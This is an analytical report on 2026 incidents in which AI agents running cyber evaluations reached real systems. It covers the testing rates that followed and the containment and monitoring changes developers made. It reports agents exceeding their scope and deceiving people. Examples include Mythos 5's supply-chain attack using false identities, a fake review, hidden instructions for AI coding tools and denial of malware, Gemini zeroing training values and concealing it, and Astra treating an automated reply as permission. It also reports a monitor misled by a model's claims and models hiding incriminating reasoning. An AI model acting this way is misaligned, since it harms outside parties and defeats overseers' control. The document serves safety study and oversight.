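Fortune (2026) quoted the view that the agents in the Anthropic incidents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". McCallion had made much the same argument about both companies. The instructions lend it some support, since Anthropic had told Claude to break into a system, told it that everything was simulated and set no limits on where it could look. Realistic details alone were not a sign that the system was real, because cyber evaluations often include them to make the results more useful.

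In two of the four cases, the exercise also broke down because the internal research model lost its target to an automatic shutdown and the early Opus 4.6 was unable to quit. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the models in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents seemed intent on completing their assigned evaluations and showed no sign of having goals of their own. Anthropic's later investigation was consistent with this, finding no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence.

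The strongest support comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript after changing something it had read. When the revised instructions let the internal research model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 kept interacting with the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. When Anthropic added a notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

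Better instructions would therefore probably have prevented at least two of the incidents, and blocking internet access would have prevented all four. Anthropic still believes that none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

### What the agents noticed

The other side argues that a well-behaved agent would have stopped when it encountered signs that the systems were real. The models did encounter such signs, and their responses varied.

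In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real but had not stopped in any of them. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the target and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic interrupted the replays to ask whether the model had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Without being asked, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. The operator had failed to state the limits, but the model could have worked them out by asking who had given it permission.

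The early Opus 4.6 also assumed that the machines it attacked were part of the exercise, and considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic is less worried about this case because the model repeatedly tried to stop, and that judgment seems right. A person who could not leave an impossible exercise might also start checking what else they could get into, though most would not use a stranger's password to read private information.

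The internal research model did more to check whether the internet it had reached was real. It ran tests but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Anthropic had praised the model in July for stopping once it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

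This does not necessarily mean that the model would have gone on indefinitely. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43%

But if its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never have stopped. Either way, the outcome was probably lucky, though the July report presented it as somewhat reassuring.

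Mythos 5 is the hardest case to defend. Soon after reaching the internet, it wrote that a security check on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading malware to the real PyPI would not be okay. One action later, it concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. From then on it interpreted new evidence to fit that belief, as when security scanners installed its package and it took them for actors in the exercise.

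Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Part of this gap is explained by the different conditions. Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model often did not address the question. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the operator's assurance that there was no internet access.

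A sensible agent would give that assurance some weight. Suppose it made Claude consider a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic detail was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent details, the odds that the internet was real would be

2^n / 99

These odds pass one to one at the seventh detail, reaching 128 to 99. In practice the details would not be independent, because anyone who faked one convincingly would probably fake others too, so Claude would need more than seven. But Claude took about 1,850 actions after reaching the internet, so although the assurance can explain why it dismissed the early signs, it hardly explains why it kept dismissing them.

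Claude also did not need to be sure that the systems were real before stopping. When Anthropic asked it for the probability that its target was a real third party, it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding at all, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. If harming strangers is 30 times as bad as finding the flag is good, Claude should continue only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Its first estimate was above that limit and its second was below it, but it had received no new evidence in between. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself, which was true but ignored what the account was for.

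Mythos 5 gave similar answers in other cases. In replays where it had admitted some risk of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

Changing the evidence did not help much either. Just before Claude committed to the malicious package, Anthropic added technical signs that the network was real. Claude then said the network might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told explicitly that it was dealing with the live public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package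 in 22% of replays.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. The company considers this weak evidence because the output can include made-up details. The replays are more convincing because they show what Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed and do not depend on working out what it believed.

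### How far each explanation goes

The open connection explains how the agents reached real companies, and the models' reasoning explains why they attacked them. Either a sealed network or a more careful agent would have prevented the harm, so evidence for one cause does not count against the other. The set-up accounts for most of what the early Opus 4.6 did, since that model tried eight times to end an impossible task, but for much less of what Mythos 5 did.

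Different models also behaved differently in the same faulty exercise, which suggests that the set-up is not the whole explanation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI model was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. The models that did harm also described the exercise as a simulation, which in this case was correct.

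Anthropic now says that leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct, though it has not found a single root cause. Each task contained a real obstacle, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic feared that these tasks made the model lazy, and it trained one version with them and one without. It also penalised unnecessary questions when training the second version. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it although it had done slightly worse in tests of its behaviour.

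This weakens the idea that an incident must be either a human error or a fault in the model. People accidentally connected the test to the internet, and people also chose a version of the model that had less practice at giving up. Calling the incidents human error is accurate if the term covers both, but misleading if it implies that checking the network settings would be enough.

Whether investigators accept a model's explanation of itself also has practical consequences. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it treated the activity as permitted based on the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. The July report had made a similar error by relying on the models' stated beliefs.

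Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, ran the tests and used AI graders to classify many of the answers. Its September findings are more credible than its July ones partly because they are less flattering to the company. METR's investigation was meant to provide an independent check, and Anthropic promised METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

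### Why the totals differ

Estimates of how many such incidents happened in 2026 range from about 30 published accounts to one commentator's count of more than 80, and press reports mention far more. Much of a difference like this can come from what is being counted. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, treats Anthropic's July disclosure as a single record. Anthropic counted three incidents from six runs, because four of the runs had attacked the same company. Counting the systems that ran the malicious package would give 15.

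Most ways of counting would treat the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, but about 700 agents took part, so a total that counts agents could reach the hundreds from that case alone. The visa forms could count as one incident or twenty. Counting published accounts avoids this inflation, but one announcement can cover several separate events, as with OpenAI's six reports in September.

Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. A list of laboratory tests would leave out the deletion of a database belonging to the company PocketOS, which happened in ordinary commercial use. A count of successful break-ins would exclude the failed attack on the Education Department's website and the false tip. A list limited to misconfigured tests would omit the UK runs in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security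 efforts* (2026) points out. A total of 80 can't be compared with one of 30 unless both state their unit and their definition of an incident.

A larger total also does not necessarily mean more independent failures, because several incidents involved the same supplier, Irregular. It built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened, and it was also involved in a case at Meta and another with Google's Gemini. After the first two laboratories' announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern" but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Later disclosures have weakened the first part of that judgement, but the shared supplier is a good reason not to treat every case as separate evidence about the models.

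Anthropic's July figures, six affected runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500), are weak evidence of how often Claude attacks a real system once it can reach one. The larger number counts runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and it does not show how many had a broken task or an agent that looked for a way out. The search had also missed the transcripts containing the January incident.

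Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because victims often do not know that anything has happened. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected its agents, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's cases became public because it searched its own records and published what it found, so a company that did not search would have fewer known cases.

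## How often agents exceed their task in controlled tests, July to November 2026

Controlled tests are a better guide than public disclosures to how often agents go beyond their task, because researchers know how many runs they started and can check them all. Disclosures leave out unnoticed incidents and most of the tasks that went as planned. In the second half of 2026, AISI published two sets of results that give rates for serious attacks on outsiders. One comes from the live internet, where AISI had not meant to test for such attacks, and the other from a simulation built to look for them.

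### The UK runs on the live internet

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, one of them new, to see how the ranges compared. An agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block harmful hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs.

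According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. It had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, so the 19 actions broke an implicit limit.

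In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install or build on. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and wrote to them under invented names. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read them.

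A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second false account to post a favourable review. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned to wait a few minutes so the review would look independent. The whole sequence lasted about 34.5 hours.

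A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the member of the public was testing the code. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

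GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. It used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

### What ten runs out of 122 can show

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are

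[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

AISI also published the number of runs for the two models involved. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions | Rate per run | 95% interval |
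|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models AISI tested most. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 run in 79, or 1.3%. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not due to chance, but the data aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the five models with no such runs.

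The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula treats the runs as independent when they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. If that agent had not found the open-source project, the total might have been much lower.

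These figures are not failure rates for products on sale, because customers can't buy the models in the configurations that AISI tested, and few customers ask an agent to break into a network. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its scope, which would have encouraged agents to go beyond it. However, some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge within scope.

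Weaker evidence suggests that the behaviour also occurs outside laboratories' tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Xbow, whose agents probe clients' systems with permission, had seen its own agents behave in internal testing in ways similar to the cheating that AISI had described earlier in July. The rates in AISI's earlier study can't be compared directly with those from the live internet, because that study counted looking up a solution online as cheating, whereas the live-internet count includes only actions beyond the test's scope that AISI considered distinct and potentially harmful.

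Willison was surprised that AISI had given the agents open internet access. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets when the classifiers were also off. AISI has since accepted that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. Open access made the attacks possible, but it does not explain why agents attacked in some runs and not others. All 122 runs had it, and AISI found no such attack in 112 of them, including 34 of Mythos 5's runs.

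### The simulated supply-chain attacks

On 28 September, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had made in July. It tested the model before release, again with the classifiers off, but this time in a simulation with no internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report, says that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model then proposed attacking targets outside the test.

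To carry out the attack, Astra chose a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities. It first submitted harmless contributions under these identities. It then submitted the malicious code and posted supportive comments from other false accounts until a reviewer approved the code.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures depend on both a model's readiness to attack and its skill, because a model that often tried but never got its code approved would score zero. Part of the gap may therefore reflect Astra's greater ability. Ability is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often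 than the older models.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but it does little to protect an operator who has left an agent to work unattended.

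AISI then explicitly limited the task to certain local systems in the instructions, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, after its own incidents, had said Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. That may be true of Claude in those exercises, but the Astra result shows that operators can't rely on clear instructions alone.

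The 29.2% figure is a rate for agents that are already in a tempting position: they have a hard task, a record of failure and a possible victim. The rate across all of an agent's work would be

s × a

where s is the share of tasks that put it in such a position and a is the chance that it then attacks. If s were one in 10,000 and a were 29.2%, about one task in 34,000 would lead to an attack. Nobody has published a reliable value for s, and it would vary greatly between, say, a company that tests networks and one that writes stock reports.

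### OpenAI's more favourable results

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of OpenAI's programming agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

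Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI drew on everyday programming tasks, few of which would give an agent much reason to attack an outsider, while AISI created a situation that gave it a strong reason. A model can behave better in ordinary work and still be more dangerous in a rare situation, particularly if it has become better at completing attacks. OpenAI's comparison is probably more relevant to most customers, and AISI's to outside companies that might be attacked, because the rare cases are the ones that affect them.

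Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a model with no observed failures in testing may still be unreliable in other settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how training related to its honeypot evaluation, which tests whether an agent misbehaves when given a tempting opportunity. If the agent met similar temptations in training, a good result may show only that it learned to avoid those.

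Cyber tests also miss some kinds of unauthorised action. In an experiment set in an AI laboratory, Anthropic found that models sometimes sabotaged research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced values needed for a training experiment with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly to attest to its work. Several other models intervened without authority but disclosed it. Persistence does not explain these cases, because the models were obstructing the task they had been given.

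### How a low rate becomes many incidents

A rate that looks negligible in a test can produce frequent incidents once agents are in wide use. The expected number is simply the number of tasks multiplied by the rate. Suppose a company's agents carry out 300,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 leads to a control incident:

300,000 × 1/100,000 = 3 incidents a day

This comes to nearly 1,100 incidents a year. If they were independent, about 95% of days would have at least one. To have only one a year, the company would need a rate of about one in 110 million.

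Testing beforehand is unlikely to reveal an incident rate of one in 100,000. The chance of seeing at least one incident in 122 runs would be about 0.1%, and a test of 54,000 tasks would have about a 58% chance (e^−0.54) of showing none. When a test finds no incidents in n independent runs, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The company would therefore need about 300,000 runs without an incident to show that the rate was below one in 100,000, which is as many tasks as its agents perform in a day.

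It could watch the agents in use instead, but this is also difficult when incidents are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms on a day with three real incidents. Staff who check 100 false alarms for each real one may well start to dismiss alarms.

The incidents may also happen in clusters. AISI's agents reused what earlier agents had left behind, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding a shared message board. An average of three incidents a day could therefore mean months with almost none and then several hundred in one day, so a company that had seen only the quiet months would badly underestimate its risk.

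### Comparison with Anthropic's records

Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 past runs. The incidents spanned six runs, according to Android Authority, so about one run in 23,500 was affected. The 8.2% rate in AISI's runs is roughly 1,900 times higher.

Most of this difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI counted unauthorised actions whether or not they succeeded, and the most serious ones failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI might have found no incidents in 122 runs, or one if the brief access to a stranger's isolated environment qualified. A result of zero would be consistent with a rate of one in 23,500.

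AISI gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic had told Claude in the three incidents that it had none. In many of the 141,006 runs, Claude may never have tried to connect.

The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. After Anthropic had found its fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the rate was one incident per 120 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably had little to do with hacking, and not because the agents had become safer.

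### Whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real and changed its behaviour. AISI had already reported in April that an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's precautions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

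The awareness could bias a measured rate in either direction. If w is the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, the measured rate is

r = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂

where r₁ is the rate of attacks when it suspects a test and r₂ the rate when it does not. Apollo's figure comes from different tests, but suppose it applied to AISI's simulation, so that w = 0.411 and r = 0.292. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, r₂ would be 0.292/0.589, or about 50%. If it attacked only when it thought nobody could be hurt, r₂ would be zero and r₁ about 71%. The measured rate is compatible with both, and with anything in between.

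In the 2026 incidents, Claude models justified attacks on real companies by treating them as part of an exercise. This was at least as common as the problem people usually worry about, that a model will behave well because it is being watched. But when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack with stronger signs that the network was real, the model expressed more doubt and attacked just as often. At least for that model in that situation, suspecting a simulation seems to have affected its behavior less than its explanations implied.

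The July runs are valuable because they involved real people and systems, but observers disagree about what Mythos 5 understood. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, told Carrier Management (2026) that the model had acted with "apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". AISI's initial analysis was mixed and did not establish when, or how far, the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent tried to make a false review look independent, which shows that it expected a reader it could deceive, but not whether it thought that reader was a real person or a character in the exercise.

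Researchers often judge whether a model is aware of being tested by what it writes while it works. OpenAI measures how often a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it, and now stresses that this captures only what the model puts into words. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count of remarks about being graded or monitored is therefore weaker evidence that a model is unaware of being tested for Astra than for earlier models.

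### How far simulated results apply to real systems

Astra could succeed in the September test only if the simulated reviewer approved its code, so its 29.2% success rate depends partly on how easy that reviewer was to fool. In July, a real maintainer and a wary member of the public stopped a similar attack. One case is too few to estimate how often real maintainers would do so, and an unpaid volunteer with a long queue of proposed changes might be easier to deceive than AISI's simulated reviewer.

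The simulation is better evidence that Astra would attempt such an attack than that the attack would succeed. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that the model might attempt this behaviour outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

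AISI also found that past incidents are useful for designing tests, and believes it could use this method on a much larger scale. Such tests can show whether a new model repeats a known failure, but they are less likely to reveal a new one. AISI calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem. Mythos 5 invented its false reviewer during an evaluation meant to measure hacking skill.

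## What AI developers changed, July to December 2026

Testing before release can miss rare misconduct, so developers also need to limit what an agent can reach and notice quickly when it does something it isn't allowed to do. After the July incidents they worked on both, and at times stopped training their most capable models. OpenAI has published far more about its changes than other laboratories have, so the public record is mostly about OpenAI.

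### Containment

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities had a gap. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, but only a "Critical" model also needs them during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which did not classify any model as Critical until GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the policy.

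OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security changes the company had already made. OpenAI now required a stronger sandbox for code written by a model and for any software that a model's output might compromise. It used several controls to cut higher-risk work off from the internet, so that an agent could not get out by taking over a single service, as it could have with the package service Artifactory. OpenAI also removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them.

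The strictest rules applied to all work involving cyber or Astra. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

Despite these measures, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the new arrangement "an offline world".

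Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown security flaws in open-source components and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security weakness. But they had not released a new version, so programs in use still contained the flaw.

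OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it also says it did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents spent days looking for one.

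Removing the internet connection is still a better defence than repairing a service that has one, because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw in that service. But if OpenAI takes tasks offline without supplying everything they require, it will create more tasks that agents can't finish honestly, and tasks like these led agents to look for a way out.

### Training agents to stop

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is also making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

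Other new training is meant to teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. In July, one agent paused because it recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is also building long exercises in which an agent must stay within its task after it comes across exposed credentials or persuasive agents.

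*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a July post on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. But it argued that training models to respect restrictions matters more than improving controls, because a model that will get round its restrictions whenever it can remains a problem even if better controls make incidents rarer. The argument is sound, though it is much harder to check whether training has worked than whether a network is closed, as the differing test results for Astra showed.

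### Detection and the replay of the July attack

OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the evaluation that led to the break-in. By August it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be a Critical model, it monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, though the figure varies a lot.

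The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both limits are met, an agent would have about an hour after detection before it is paused. The July agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so pausing them after an hour would have limited the spread considerably. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdown for severe cases.

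OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity of the July agents with its current monitors running. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

This is weaker evidence than a live test would be. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so it was testing them on a case they had been adjusted to catch. The replay also could not show whether live agents would behave differently if they knew about the monitors. OpenAI ran the replay itself and published no independent validation.

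The replay also did not test whether people would act on an early alert. In June, OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after one. Responders are more likely to act if most alerts are genuine. The replay result does not include a false alarm rate for ordinary work, so even a monitor that flagged everything would have passed.

The agents had regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the break-in began. If the margin was close to 30 hours, the alert would have come more than a day after they regained access.

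The September escape was closer to a live test, because nobody knew in advance that it would happen. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. But this one case is limited evidence of how reliable the monitors are. A system that caught only half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one, and escapes that the monitors miss are less likely to become known.

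OpenAI has extended a form of monitoring to customers' agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic found that users tend to approve almost every request, so this fallback is not very strong.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work while they made these changes. The table gives the scope of each pause and, where known, when the work resumed.

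| Developer | What stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advanced models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Resumed one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold when announced on 18 August | Went ahead on 28 August |
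| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments | Announced on 31 August | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | From 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Release shelved |

OpenAI said its two-week pause in August covered models intended for release. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause was narrower than some headlines implied. The prototype behind most of the July attack was never intended for release, but OpenAI had separately quarantined it.

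OpenAI said in its announcement that it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber ability. In an interview quoted by thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. If the models were misaligned, better sandboxes alone would not have been enough reason to start again, and OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest run. OpenAI was still describing that run as on hold two days before it went ahead.

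The September pause was much broader but lasted only 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after repairing the weaknesses its testing agents had found and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because it concerned a model's behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model for this reason means giving up revenue, so the decision is more convincing than a statement of principle. But an unreleased model can still pose a risk inside the company, as in the July incident, which involved a model that no customer ever used. Work on the series also continued, and AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December.

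Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after stopping its own cyber evaluations in July, it also halted those run by outside companies. This was sensible because its supplier Irregular had played a part in the earlier incidents.

### Restricted release of models with strong cyber ability

A model that can find unknown flaws can help companies fix them or criminals exploit them. Developers have tried to favour the companies by deciding who gets access.

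In December 2025, before the incidents, OpenAI said it was preparing a trusted-access programme for qualifying users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. It also reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* argues against simply blocking dangerous requests, on the grounds that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Hugging Face had run into this problem in July 2026.

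Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected partners and paired the first of them with an initiative to secure critical software. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

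Restricting the whole model is safer if safeguards can fail, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. But it also denies the model to people who would use it for unrelated work. OpenAI's approach gives those people access but relies heavily on refusals, and attackers had repeatedly persuaded models that they were taking part in authorised security tests.

Vetting users involves a similar choice. Suppose 2,000 organisations apply for access and 20 of them are fronts for attackers. A check that rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of the genuine defenders admits 2 attackers and 1,782 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 99% of the attackers but half the defenders admits an average of 0.2 attackers and 990 defenders. It therefore turns away another 440 defenders for each additional attacker it keeps out:

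(1,782 − 990) / (2 − 0.2) = 440

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage attackers could do with the model and what they would use without it. In an action plan of April 2026, OpenAI pointed out that criminal groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because so many organisations run old or badly patched systems. It concluded that cyber capabilities should be neither released without restriction nor confined to a few chosen organisations. The ARTEX attacks later that year support its point about criminal groups, since most of the operators that the FBI examined used cheap Chinese models.

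OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider access, but the argument for it is reasonable for abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere. It is weaker for a model like Astra, because restricted release gives defenders a head start until open-weight models catch up. The head start helps only those who have access or who install the fixes that others find, and a small hospital with an outdated server may not be among them. Anyone who steals a vetted customer's credentials would also get access.

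### OpenAI's reporting framework

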